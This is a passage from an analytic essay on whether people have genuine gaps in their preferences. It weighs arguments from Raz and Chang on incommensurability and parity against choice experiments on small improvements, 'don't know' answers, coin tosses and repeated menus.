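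Raz makes room for such wants. According to *Beyond 'Rationalism'* (Bridges, 2023), he describes a "thick" kind of desire, an attachment that reason does not require but that can fit with what a person has reason to do. He also admits there is much more to say about how the will leads people to do one thing rather than another. A woman who chooses music because of an attachment she already had did not have a gap in her preferences, even if neither career was better.

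Perhaps people always form a preference by the time they have to choose. Elson quotes a passage from Raz in which having to choose makes people think harder until they realise, or think they realise, that they want one option more. Elson rejects this as a description of deliberation. He says that he often seems to "plump without forming desires", and can see afterwards that the opposite choice would have fitted his wants just as well. One philosopher's introspection is weak evidence, but it is at least about preference rather than value.

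Bridges undermines another motive for supposing that there is a preference behind every choice. Suppose someone asks a woman why she drove downtown, and she answers that she went to get a haircut. Her answer is often all the explanation anyone wants, even though it leaves out why she drove instead of taking the train. Bridges thinks Raz and the rationalists wrongly assume that a complete explanation of an action must include why the person did it rather than something else. If Bridges is right, a woman can take up music because she loves playing, and neither her reasons nor her will has to rank music above law.

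The claim that the will "selects" music could therefore describe several different events. We can tell these apart by imagining that the law firm repeats its offer the next day on the same terms, and that she could change her mind without losing anything.

| What happened when she chose music | Preference before | Preference after | Her response to the repeated offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She merely picked it | No | No | She could just as easily take law |
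| She adopted a plan | No | No | She sticks to the plan, but if she reconsiders, she again prefers neither |
| She formed a preference | No | Yes | She would rather have music |
| She acted on an existing preference | Yes | Yes | She would rather have music, as she did before |

Adopting a plan is the easiest of these to mistake for forming a preference. A plan settles what she will do, and it can lead her to turn down the repeated offer without comparing the careers again. Following it also changes her later options. After two years at a conservatoire, she may prefer finishing her training to starting again at law school. But that preference is between a half-finished musical training and a late start in law. She may still have no preference between the two careers as they stood at the beginning.

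The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that choosing a career can shift a person's preferences towards it by deepening her appreciation of what it offers. A musician's present preference for music therefore does not show whether she preferred it, or had a gap in her preferences, when she chose. Raz's account is compatible with every row of the table, so it cannot establish that people in this position lack a preference.

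### Chang on reasons that commitments create

On Raz's account, people use their will to choose among options without changing the reasons for them. Chang argues in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009) that people can also create reasons by willing. "Given" reasons do not depend on an act of will, while will-based reasons exist because a person has willed something to be a reason. Chang uses this distinction to explain why one rational person may have most reason to work on Wall Street while another has most reason to teach or go scuba diving. Will-based reasons matter only when given reasons fail to settle a choice, so nobody can create a sufficient reason for murder just by willing it.

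In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) applies the idea to relationships. In her example, Harry needs another $50 to see a Broadway show. Most people have no reason to give it to him, but someone who has committed to Harry after an on-again, off-again relationship may have a reason to pay for his ticket, or even to give him a kidney. Chang argues that to commit to Harry is to will that his interests be reasons for oneself. The commitment is not a promise, since Harry need not know about it, and she argues that it is not at its core a belief, desire, intention or plan either. It may have been perfectly rational either to make this commitment or not to make it.

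Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create a reason by an act of will. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds it "not credible" that adopting an end is enough to give a person a reason to pursue it. Raz also denies that having an end gives a person a reason to pursue it, although in *Instrumental Rationality* he allows that having worthwhile ends can affect her reasons in other ways. Elson points out that making a promise creates a reason by changing the facts, and finds it much less clear that an act of will could create one without changing them.

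In support of her view, Chang observes that people often go on deliberating after concluding that neither option is better, and that this can seem rational. If the options were equally good, further thought would be a waste of time. Chang suggests that these people are creating reasons, not just discovering them. Elson replies that deliberation has other benefits. He once kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding the one that seemed best, partly to reassure himself that he was not making a costly mistake. By contrast, if one bunch of bananas is riper and another is bigger, neither may be better, but it would be silly to spend long deciding.

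Elson's examples also show that deliberation is a poor sign of a preference gap. People may think for a long time about options they can rank, and hardly at all about options they cannot.

Suppose that Chang is right and that the woman commits to music. Before the commitment, her given reasons did not settle whether to pursue music or law, but she may still have mildly preferred music, since people can commit to something they already want. Afterwards she has most reason to pursue music, and presumably she ought to prefer it. But she may not, since a commitment is not a desire, and a committed musician can have days when she would rather be a lawyer. If a preference does normally follow, commitments close gaps in preference, and the number of gaps that remain becomes important.

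Chang also allows that people may drift into a career without committing to it, as she thinks many law students do. Someone who drifts into law because her family are all lawyers may never have formed a preference for it over music. This drifter is a more promising example of a gap in preference than the committed musician, although she could have preferred the easier path from the start.

### Refusing money for a spouse or a friend

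Another of Raz's arguments seems to connect value with attitudes more closely. Most people would indignantly refuse a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argued that such refusals have symbolic significance because they express the judgement that companionship and money are incommensurable. He thought that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". In his view, someone who thinks that companionship and money can be compared has made no mistake, but is incapable of having companions or friends. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the belief is part of what makes the relationship what it is.

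If Raz is right, everyone with a spouse or a friend believes that some goods are incommensurable. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs his argument as one of elimination. People's refusal to trade friendship for money expresses a high regard for friendship, which they would not have if they believed it was worse than money or equally good. If they believed it was better, they should be willing to buy a friend for a suitable price, but they are not. The only remaining explanation is that they believe the two are incomparable.

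Chang has several objections. Believing that a friendship is worth more than a dollar surely does not disqualify anyone from being a friend. Someone may have friends before she ever considers whether friendship and money are comparable, and an opinion she forms later cannot show that they were never friends. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable does not express a higher regard for either. When people call friendship "incomparable", they may mean that it is incomparably *better*.

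Raz himself described a ranking that would explain why people refuse both to sell friends and to buy them. They might care most about avoiding a direct exchange of friendship for money, next about having friendship, and last about having money. Spelled out as a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst, this becomes:

1. Having a friendship, with no exchange
2. Having money, with no exchange
3. Having a friendship acquired by paying for it
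4. Having money acquired by giving up a friendship

A person with this ranking will not sell a friend she has, because the first outcome is better than the fourth, and will not use her money to buy one, because the second is better than the third. She refuses to trade in either direction even though her preferences over these outcomes are complete. The ranking does not by itself explain why people who would never give up a friend for cash may give one up for a better-paid job far away. Taking the job is not a direct exchange, so they are choosing between the first two outcomes, and the ranking favours keeping the friend. Chang again answers by describing the options more finely.

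People care about the difference between selling a friend and moving for a job, so it is reasonable here to describe the outcomes by how they came about. Without some such restriction, a defender of completeness could redescribe almost any pair of options until the gap disappeared. Raz accepted that such rankings fit people's choices, but replied that they do not represent people's "actual valuations". As evidence, he said that most of us do not think people who forgo friendship for money act against reason. Chang answers that sometimes we should think so, for instance about someone who has life's necessities but no close relationships and still pursues luxuries instead of friends. Even if Raz is right about what people believe, he needs evidence about their valuations, and their refusals alone do not provide it.

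The main difficulty for premise 2 is that a firm refusal may express a strict preference. Suppose a woman turns down a million dollars to leave her husband for a month, and then turns down two million. The extra million makes no difference, as in the small-improvement test, but that test requires that she prefer neither option to begin with, and she may have preferred staying all along. Chang calls one good "emphatically better" than another if it is better and would remain so however much the other were improved. A close friendship might be emphatically better than a million dollars, even if an awkward acquaintance with the local butcher is not.

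A useful test for a gap in preference is whether the person could as easily have chosen the other option. The woman with a gap between law and music could take either job without feeling that she had given up what she really wanted. The indignant wife could not accept the money without that feeling, so her refusal is weak evidence of a gap. She may still have one, because she may be refusing to compare her husband with money at all.

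Elizabeth Anderson defended constitutive incommensurability on different grounds. She argued that if there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, there is no truth about how they compare. It would be pointless, for example, to rank every work of art ever made. Chang replies that almost any comparison could have a point in some situation. For example, the judges of a youth art contest might have to decide between a bad poem and some subway graffiti. Anderson may still be right that people have no preference between many things they have never had a reason to compare, but a defender of definition D can easily dismiss these gaps in preference.

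### Premises that would complete the inference

The most promising bridge goes through what the person herself judges:

1. The woman judges that neither career is better and that they are not equally good.
2. She prefers one career only if she judges it to be better, and is indifferent only if she judges them to be equally good.
3. So she neither prefers one of the careers nor is indifferent between them.

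This argument is valid, and it does not require her judgement to be true. Its weak point is the second premise. Maya and Tom would be exceptions to it if they accepted that the careers are on a par, and so would anyone with the attachments that Raz describes. A researcher could test the premise by asking the same people for their value judgements and their preferences about the same pairs of options. If people who judge that neither option is better, and that the two are not equally good, usually still report a firm preference, the premise fails for most of them. It has to hold often enough for the gaps to be more than curiosities, though it need not hold for everyone.

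Another argument is that when two options are incomparable, rationality forbids preferring either one or being indifferent, and that people comply. This argument requires three things, all hard to supply, and fails if any is missing. The first is a philosophical argument that the options are incomparable and not merely on a par, since parity permits either preference. The second is a reason why a harmless liking for music would be irrational when music is incomparable with law, and Raz's own account suggests that it would not be. The third is evidence that people's preferences obey the rule.

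The remaining, more modest possibility is that rationality permits a gap when neither option is better and they are not equally good, and that some people in this position have one. The first claim answers the objection that a gap must be a failure to think hard enough, because there may be no further fact about the careers for the person to discover. But the second claim is most of what premise 2 says, and no theory of value can establish it. Establishing it requires measurements of individual people that allow them to report having no preference, check whether they are indifferent by improving each option in turn, and distinguish a preference from a mere pick or a plan.

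## Detecting preference gaps in experiments

If an experimenter makes the woman choose between law and music, the recorded answer will look the same whether she prefers that career or has merely picked it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example from interviews by Keswani and colleagues. They asked a participant to give a kidney either to a patient with one dependent, who would live another 10 years, or to a patient with no dependents, who would live another 20. The participant thought about what the 10 years would mean to a child, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A dataset containing only the final choice would not show this distress. But the distress does not prove a preference gap, because people can also agonise over a choice when they know which option they prefer.

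Asking the woman the same question repeatedly does not show whether she has a preference gap. Suppose she chooses law six times out of ten. She may have a gap or be indifferent, and in either case pick arbitrarily each time. She may also slightly prefer law but make mistakes, or like leaving the matter to chance. Researchers therefore need something besides forced choices, and they have mainly used three methods.

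| Method | Sign of a gap | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct report | She answers that she can't rank the options | She has a preference but doesn't know it, or wants to avoid the effort of choosing |
| Small improvement | She ranks neither option higher, before or after the improvement | She ignores the improvement, or repeats her earlier answer |
| Choosing a coin toss | She leaves the choice to chance at several different odds | She likes mixing the options, or makes mistakes |

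Some researchers ask people to report their preferences directly and also pay them according to an estimate of their preferences. This gives people a financial reason to rank only the options they have a view on.

### Law or art

Messerli and Reuter turned the small-improvement test into an online questionnaire. They asked 99 people to imagine that they could have a successful career in either law or art. Participants could answer that law was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. Messerli and Reuter then added two extra holidays to the legal career and repeated the question. Finally, they asked participants to compare the legal career with and without the holidays. Another 97 people answered the same questions about two law firms, which served as an easy case.

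At first, 42 of the 99 people ranked neither law nor art higher. After the improvement, 33 of those 42 still ranked neither higher, and the other nine chose law. Among the people who at first ranked neither law firm higher, only 9.8% still ranked neither higher once one firm offered the holidays. So most people who ranked neither law nor art higher were not treating them as they would treat two equally good jobs.

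The test also requires people to prefer the improved option to the original, and only 20 of the 33 called law with the holidays better than law without them. The other 13 apparently did not see the holidays as an improvement, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they had a gap. So 20 of the 99 participants showed the full pattern. In a second study, about choosing between an evening with friends and doing sport, the improvement was one dollar, and about 17 of 105 participants gave all three answers.

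Careless answering could produce the pattern by accident, but the easy cases suggest it rarely does. Only one of the 97 people who compared the law firms gave all three answers, and four of the 104 who compared two fitness clubs did so. The figure of one in five is not an estimate of how many people have gaps, because each participant considered only one pair of options. Someone who firmly preferred art to law might have had a gap between law and medicine.

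The wording is a more serious problem. Messerli and Reuter distinguish preference from value and meant to ask about preferences, but the answer options used the words "better" and "worse". Someone who thinks that neither career is better, but who would rather be an artist, could truthfully answer "neither better nor worse". Some of the 20 may therefore have had complete preferences, like Maya and Tom in the earlier example.

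Messerli and Reuter also consider whether participants simply didn't know enough about the options. Nobody can be sure how a career will turn out, but most people know what an evening with friends is like, and the results for that choice were similar. They add that if participants had slight preferences they could not detect, the improvement should have settled the choice for most of them. The small-improvement test still cannot rule out that participants didn't know how much each aspect of a career should count.

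### Holidays as a test of incomparability

In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tried to find out whether people regard such careers as incomparable or as roughly comparable, a category in which they include parity. They asked 155 people about law and architecture, and 71 of them ranked neither career higher. These 71 then stated how many extra holidays, from 0 to 21, would lead them to choose one of the careers, and rated how important holidays were to them.

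Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers are incomparable, a person who chooses law because of the extra holidays must be responding to the holidays alone. People who care more about holidays should then need fewer of them to choose law. If the careers are roughly comparable, the number needed should depend mostly on how rough the comparison is, and little on how much people care about holidays. The correlation between the number of holidays people needed and how important holidays were to them was −0.07, which is not statistically significant. Messerli and Reuter took this as evidence that people find the careers roughly comparable.

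The test is weak because rough comparability also predicts a negative correlation. On the weighting that favours fulfilment, the woman's totals are 5.2 for law and 6.8 for music, so she will prefer law only if the extra holidays are worth more than 1.6 to her. If each holiday is worth 0.2, she needs nine of them, and if each is worth only 0.1, she needs 17. Caring more about holidays lowers the number whether or not the careers are comparable, so the missing correlation is equally hard for both views to explain. With only 71 people, the true correlation could still be as low as about −0.3. Participants also had no way to say that no number of holidays would persuade them, although that is the answer one would most expect from someone who finds the careers incomparable.

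Premise 2 does not depend on this dispute, and another result from the same study is more useful for assessing the premise. On average, participants asked for about nine holidays before they would choose. An indifferent person who values holidays should need only one. Some participants may have answered as if they were bargaining with an employer, but the average suggests that many had a wide range in which they preferred neither career.

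### Drinks, events, courses and countries

Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked 151 people to name their own pair of drinks, events or courses of study that they could not rank, whereas earlier studies gave everyone the same pair of options. The improvement was a 5% discount on one of the two. In a second study, 161 people named two countries and imagined living in one of them for either one year or 25 years, and the improvement was an extra dollar a week.

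| Choice | Ranked neither higher after the improvement | Of these, called the improved option better than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 | 6 |
| Two events | 14 | 3 |
| Two courses of study | 29 | 17 |
| Two countries, for one year | 39 | 13 |
| Two countries, for 25 years | 42 | 22 |

Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people show the full pattern only when the choice is important, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The difference between one year and 25 years abroad was only marginally significant (p = 0.084), and the size of the improvement grew with the importance of the choice. An extra dollar a week comes to $52 over one year but $1,300 over 25, and 5% of the cost of a degree is far more than 5% of the price of a coffee, as Reuter and Messerli point out. People may have taken the improvement seriously in the important cases simply because it was worth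 more.

Strangely, 15 of the 21 people in the first row saw no advantage in getting the same drink for less money. Reuter and Messerli therefore asked 103 new participants only this last question. Between 85% and 91% of them, depending on the kind of option, called the discounted version better. This suggests an order effect, in which the earlier questions changed people's answers to the last one.

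Part of the difference could arise because the people in the table had already ignored the discount once, so they probably cared less about discounts than most. But this can't explain all of it. About 55 people named drinks, and if 15% of them saw no advantage in a discount, as in the control group, that would be only about eight people. The earlier questions must have influenced at least some of the others.

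Reuter and Messerli suggest that people sort options into coarse classes, much as a teacher sorts essays into grades, and that a small discount isn't enough to move a drink into a higher class. Once people have dismissed the discount when comparing two different drinks, they go on dismissing it when they compare the discounted drink with the same drink at its original price. If that is right, the order effect could distort the count of gaps in either direction. Some people may have preferred the discounted drink to the original even though their answers didn't show it, which would make the full pattern more common than the table suggests. Others may have treated all drinks in the same class as equal from the start, which is closer to indifference than to a gap. A better experiment would put unrelated questions between the three comparisons and increase the discount until the person's choice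 changed.

Participants were also instructed to identify options that they "could not tell" apart in value. That phrase describes ignorance at least as well as it does a lack of preference.

### Paying people according to their estimated preferences

None of these participants had anything to gain from thinking hard about their answers. Reuter and Messerli note that confronting people with important choices in an experiment would be extremely difficult, financially and ethically. Economists who want real consequences have therefore mostly studied gambles for money.

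Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people online to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. In a separate part of the experiment, they made the same comparisons but had to choose one of the gambles.

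Nielsen and Rigotti needed to reward honest answers without forcing anyone to choose, so they used each participant's rankings to estimate her preferences. They told participants that this estimate would decide which of two other gambles they received, and that "don't know" answers would not affect it. A participant who guesses that she prefers the riskier gamble may distort the estimate and receive a riskier gamble than she wants, so she has a reason to answer "don't know" instead. Only one participant in ten, chosen at random, received a bonus.

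In the main sample, 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but participants gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who used it did so in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, and nobody used it in more than 17. If the answers are accurate, more than a third of the participants have incomplete preferences, although an economist who assumed completeness would seldom be wrong about a particular pair. Nielsen and Rigotti draw a similar conclusion, and think that forced choices are a fairly good guide to people's tastes in simple experiments.

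Participants seem to have distinguished a gap from indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two exactly the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". They also tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs, and gaps between gambles with very different payoffs. About 80% of the preferences relevant to the reported gaps were consistent with theories of incomplete preferences. These theories imply, for example, that a participant who could not rank gamble A against gamble B should not rank A below B once A pays more whatever happens.

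Nielsen and Rigotti infer that most of the gaps came from people's unclear attitudes to risk, rather than from ignorance of the odds. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported one. This matters for premise 2 because a better forecast cannot close a gap that comes from unclear attitudes to risk.

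The answers do not show, however, whether people lacked a preference or had one that they could not identify. When those who had answered "don't know" were later asked why, 75% chose the explanation that they did not know which gamble they preferred, and only 17% chose the explanation that they did not know how to compare the gambles. Dorr and colleagues suspect that people confuse having no preference with not knowing what they prefer, and both results are consistent with that view.

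The figure was much higher in another version of the experiment, in which Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new participants some comparisons with missing information or complicated arithmetic. Of these participants, 76% answered "don't know" at least once. In one comparison, each gamble paid either $14 or an unknown amount, and the unknown amounts differed. In others, participants had to work out the payoffs from long formulas with unknown terms. The result is good evidence that people will say "don't know" when they have reason to. But it is little evidence of lasting gaps in preferences, since many of these participants could have ranked the gambles if someone had told them the amounts.

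### Why reversals are not a count of gaps

Nielsen and Rigotti also report that 98% of their main sample had incomplete preferences if "indirectly revealed" gaps are included. They counted such a gap whenever someone ranked one gamble higher when they could answer "don't know", but chose the other gamble when they could not. This happened in 14% of the cases where a participant had stated a preference, and 95% of participants did it at least once.

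That figure would be high even if everyone had complete preferences and sometimes made mistakes. Suppose that a person states a preference in 45 comparisons and that there is a 5% chance of a reversal in each one. The chance of at least one reversal is then

$$1 - 0.95^{45} \approx 0.90.$$

Mistakes of this kind were probably common. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, participants ranked it higher only 89% of the time.

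Nielsen and Rigotti have a better argument for hidden gaps than the 98% total. The comparisons in which many people reversed their preferences were largely the same ones in which others answered "don't know", with correlations of about 0.8, as we would expect if both came from gaps. But people also make more mistakes when two gambles are almost equally attractive, which is also when they are most likely to be unsure which they prefer. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data can't distinguish hidden gaps from preferences that vary at random. The 39% who reported a gap are therefore much stronger evidence for premise 2 than the 98%.

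Other direct reports of indecision vary widely with the method. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's review, only about 10% of people expressed indecision in experiments from the 1980s, where answering "I do not know" let the experimenter choose for them. In a 2015 study by Cubitt and co-authors, 87% marked at least one preference as unsure, but they still had to say where they would switch from one option to the other. People seem much more willing to say they are unsure when they keep control of the decision.

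### Coin tosses and unknown urns

Both a person who has no preference between two options and a person who is indifferent may be happy to leave the choice to chance. Reuter and Messerli asked participants whether a coin toss would be an appropriate way to choose between the two options they had named. Among people whose choice between courses of study remained unsettled after the discount, 15 of 29 accepted the coin toss, compared with 14 of 25 among those whose choice the discount settled. The results for drinks and events also showed no significant difference. The importance of the choice had a larger effect. Three quarters of participants would toss a coin to decide where to spend one year, but only half would do so for 25 years. An experimenter therefore can't identify a gap by asking once about a coin toss. These results don't refute Chang's claim that a coin toss cannot properly settle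 a hard comparison, because that claim is about what people should do.

A series of choices is more informative than a single choice. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered people €15 for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn A held a known mixture of 100 red and black balls, while Urn B held 100 in unknown proportions. Participants made 21 choices as the number of winning balls in Urn A fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five. Each time, they could choose either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device chose for them.

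The design makes a series of small improvements to Urn A. If a person with complete preferences is indifferent between Urn B and an Urn A with 40 winning balls, she should prefer Urn A when it has 45. So according to standard theories, she should choose the "indifferent" answer at most once. Someone who can only say that the chance of winning from Urn B is between 33% and 47% may choose that answer for 35, 40 and 45 winning balls.

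Of the 35 participants whose choices Cettolin and Riedl analysed, 48% chose "indifferent" at least twice. They had excluded 20 others who made an obviously bad choice, such as taking the unknown urn when Urn A was certain to win, but the results were much the same with everyone included. To check for mistakes, they ran another experiment with a certain payment of €7.50 in place of the unknown urn. Only 10% then chose "indifferent" at least twice, so neither carelessness nor failure to notice a difference of five balls can easily explain the original result. When they raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20, people chose "indifferent" at higher numbers of winning balls in Urn A, as we would expect if their preferences had gaps.

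A taste for randomising was harder to exclude. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may toss a coin between the urns as a hedge, because this makes her chances depend less on the unknown urn. In 2015, Cettolin and Riedl treated everyone who showed the pattern as having incomplete preferences. The published version, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, is more cautious. In a further experiment, about half of the people who showed the pattern fitted incomplete preferences, a third fitted a liking for the mixture, and the rest fitted both explanations. The finding that "about half" of subjects have such gaps therefore needs correcting, because about half show the pattern but only roughly a quarter of all participants fit incomplete preferences alone.

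These gaps also come from beliefs about what the urns contain. Participants could inspect the urns after the experiment, and anyone who had counted the balls beforehand would have found it easy to choose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preferences can be incomplete than that they remain incomplete when people know more.

### Separating gaps from hedging and noise

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tried to rule out a taste for hedging with a stricter test. They showed 218 people pairs of shapes and let them bet that the left shape was larger, bet that the right one was, or mix the two bets in any proportion. Participants also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize at known odds. They could give either a single chance of winning above which they would take the lottery, or a range of chances within which they would accept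 a coin toss between the lottery and the bet.

Suppose someone gives a range from 45% to 55% for both bets. She then accepts a coin toss between the left bet and a lottery with a 54% chance of winning, when she could have had the lottery itself. She does the same for the right bet. If her preferences are complete, she must like each coin toss at least as much as the lottery. If she also has a standard taste for hedging, she must like an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as much as the lottery. But this mixture gives her the lottery half the time and a random guess about the shapes the other half, so her chance of winning is 52%, which she cannot reasonably like as much as 54%. If she has a preference gap, there is no contradiction, because she can accept each coin toss without liking it at least as much as the lottery.

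Halevy and colleagues' formal tests make weaker assumptions than this example, so that complete preferences can explain more of the answers. Participants mixed the bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these rounds, and a taste for hedging another 38%. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences. They regard 30% as a lower bound, since people with incomplete preferences may also give answers that happen to fit complete ones.

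One comparison from the experiment is especially relevant to choices between careers. Participants were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles, with success rates of 58% and 55%. But they gave at least one range in 54% of the rounds with rectangles and only 32% of those with squares. With the squares, half of the answers rated both bets at exactly 50%, which suggests indifference. Rectangles differ in both length and width, so this supports the idea that gaps arise when people have to weigh several dimensions, and not just when a comparison is difficult. However, these gaps are again about a matter of fact, which participants could settle by measuring the shapes.

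Halevy and colleagues also criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's method of payment. It does not guarantee that honest answers are the most profitable, and someone who would most like to randomise has no way to express this. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that the method lacks a theoretical guarantee, but argue from their checks that people answered honestly in practice. The criticism therefore makes the exact figure of 39% less reliable, but gives little reason to think that most of the reported gaps were invented.

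Noise is a greater threat to methods based on mixing. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) let 900 people divide their chances between two lotteries, and later offered them a choice between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had made. People who had mixed because they liked the mixture would be expected to choose it again, entirely or almost entirely. People who preferred one lottery, but inconsistently, would be expected to give more weight to whichever option contained more of that lottery. Of the answers that had mixed the lotteries, 75% to 80% fitted inconsistent preferences and fewer than 15% fitted a liking for the mixture.

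Participants in Adeney's experiment could also skip a question and accept an unknown lottery instead. They did so for 10% to 15% of the original questions, and Adeney treats this as a sign that they were unsure of their preferences. The measure is rough, because some people with gaps would surely rather make an arbitrary mixture than accept an unknown lottery, and arbitrary answers would fit the pattern for inconsistent preferences about half the time. Even so, most people who mixed lotteries with known odds seem to have leaned towards one of them, so a mixture alone is poor evidence of a gap.

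*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choice data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. Most models of incomplete preferences assume transitivity, while the best-known models of intransitive preferences assume completeness. If people violate both at once, an experimenter who assumes transitivity in order to find gaps may misclassify some of their answers. This is a practical consequence of Raleigh's point that the small-improvement pattern does not determine which of the two conditions a person violates.

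Another approach is to test which model best fits all of a person's choices, instead of looking for one revealing answer. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021, updated 2025) let people select several options at once so that they could express indifference. In one part of the experiment, they could also avoid or delay a choice at a small cost. Incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of participants and ordinary utility maximisation those of 33%, but almost half did not fit any of the models well.

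## Testing whether the gaps last

The experiments described so far looked for gaps on a single occasion, but premise 2 requires stable ones, which persist over time, with fuller information and after reflection. Making the choice might also close a gap, since a woman who takes up music may come to prefer it. A tester can check for each of these separately:

| Test | What the tester does | Result that counts against a stable gap |
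|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the woman about law and music again some months later | She now ranks them, and gives the same ranking the time after that |
| Information | Tells her how long lawyers work, what musicians earn and so on | Ordinary facts like these are enough for her to rank the careers |
| Reflection | Gives her time and a good reason to think | She reaches a ranking and still accepts it later |
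| Her own choice | Lets her choose, then offers a free swap | She would now rather have the career she chose |

The tester has to repeat the small-improvement test each time, because someone who used to have a gap may have become indifferent.

The information and reflection tests also need a limit. Without one, a defender of complete preferences can always say that one more fact or one more week of thought would have closed the gap, and no experiment could refute that. A fair test includes the facts a person could reasonably find out and allows as much thought as people give to decisions of that importance.

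### Fifteen menus, five times

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, ran an experiment that comes close to the repetition test. They recruited 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn and showed them 15 menus, each with two, three or four gambles for prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Everyone saw each menu five times, for a total of 75 decisions, and got no feedback. Each time, participants could pick a gamble or select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters paid out one of the 75 decisions, chosen at random. Anyone who had deferred that decision had to make it then, and lost 50 pence or cents.

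| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fitted a single ranking without ties (ordinal utility maximisation) | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices also fitted expected utility theory | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Deferred at least once | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Participants deferred only about 2% of all decisions, and practice hardly changed this, with 98 deferrals in the first round and 97 in the last. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes "tentative" incompleteness, where a person has yet to rank the options but might do so with more thought or information, from "assertive" incompleteness, where she maintains that they cannot be ranked. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the steady rate of deferral is evidence of the assertive kind.

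But a steady total does not show that the same people kept the same gaps. In all, 82 people deferred at least once, but only 22 of them, or 7% of all participants, deferred all five times on some menu. The other 60 eventually chose from every menu they had deferred on. Some may have formed a preference, while others may have picked something without having one.

Of the 22 persistent deferrers, 20 always deferred on the same pair of gambles. This was not chance. Participants deferred on that pair about 12.5% of the time, and if each of them had deferred at random at that rate, the expected number who did so all five times would have been

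$$308 \times 0.125^5 \approx 0.01.$$

These 20 people kept deferring, but probably not because of a gap in their preferences. The pair involved awkward probabilities such as 62.5% and 17.5%, and Dohmen and Gerasimou suspect that people deferred partly to avoid the effort of comparing them. Choices from a simpler pair in the experiment support this suspicion. One gamble in that pair offered a 30% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 20, and the other offered a 40% chance of 9 and a 35% chance of 24. The awkward pair was the same two gambles with every chance of winning halved. In the unanimity model, halving the chances makes no difference, so a person who has a gap for one pair also has one for the other. Yet only two people always deferred on the simpler pair, so at least 18 of the 20 chose from it at least once.

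Each deferral also had an expected cost of less than a penny, because participants paid the fee only if the deferred decision was the one in 75 that counted. Someone who disliked arithmetic could easily have thought it worth paying that to avoid the calculation.

### Why learning cuts both ways

The rise from 34% to 57.5% is a problem for premise 2. If people come to choose consistently just by seeing the same options again, many of the gaps that researchers find on a first encounter may be preferences that people have not yet worked out. Dohmen and Gerasimou also looked at pairs from which a participant had chosen one gamble in the first round and the other in the last, and asked which gamble the participant now preferred. Participants named the more recent choice in about 71% of cases and the earlier one in 25.5%. They reported a gap, by answering "I don't know", in only 3.5%.

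Switching can also come from indifference. For each of 80 participants, all 75 choices fitted a complete ranking, but for 46 of these people this was true only if they were indifferent between some of the gambles.

On the other hand, practice reduced mistakes without much reducing deferrals. In the first round, 50 people deferred at least once, and only 15 of them were consistent in the choices they did make. In the last round, 46 people deferred, and 34 of them were otherwise consistent. The total number of deferrals barely changed, so these people did not become more consistent just by making fewer choices. Most of them were now behaving as the unanimity model suggests, choosing consistently among some options and declining to choose among others. If deferral were just a beginner's mistake, we would expect it to have become rarer too.

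Consistent choices don't show that a person has complete preferences either. Someone whose preferences don't rank two gambles can pick one in the first round, remember that choice and repeat it four times. She can also follow a simple rule, such as always taking the safer gamble. Dohmen and Gerasimou interpret the faster decisions as a sign that people were discovering or constructing their preferences, but remembering earlier choices or following a simple rule would also make people faster.

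Repeating choices doesn't always make people more rational. In an experiment by John Hey, which Dohmen and Gerasimou review, 53 people chose from the same 100 pairs of gambles on five different days, and Hey reported no evidence of improvement. A later experiment by Birnbaum and Schmidt, in which 54 people saw 20 pairs four times each, did find improvement.

Choices between money gambles may be a poor guide to choices between careers or friendships. Every prize in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment was money, so once participants understood the odds, they only had to decide how much risk to take. A general preference for safety settles many such choices, and 52 of the 53 people who fitted expected utility theory throughout were averse to risk. The woman has no comparably simple rule for weighing income against fulfilment, and she can't practise by choosing a career five times in an hour. The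 experiment may therefore exaggerate how easily people learn to rank options. But it may also exaggerate how often they have gaps, because participants had to compare probabilities given to three decimal places, and people choosing careers don't.

### The same pair in different menus

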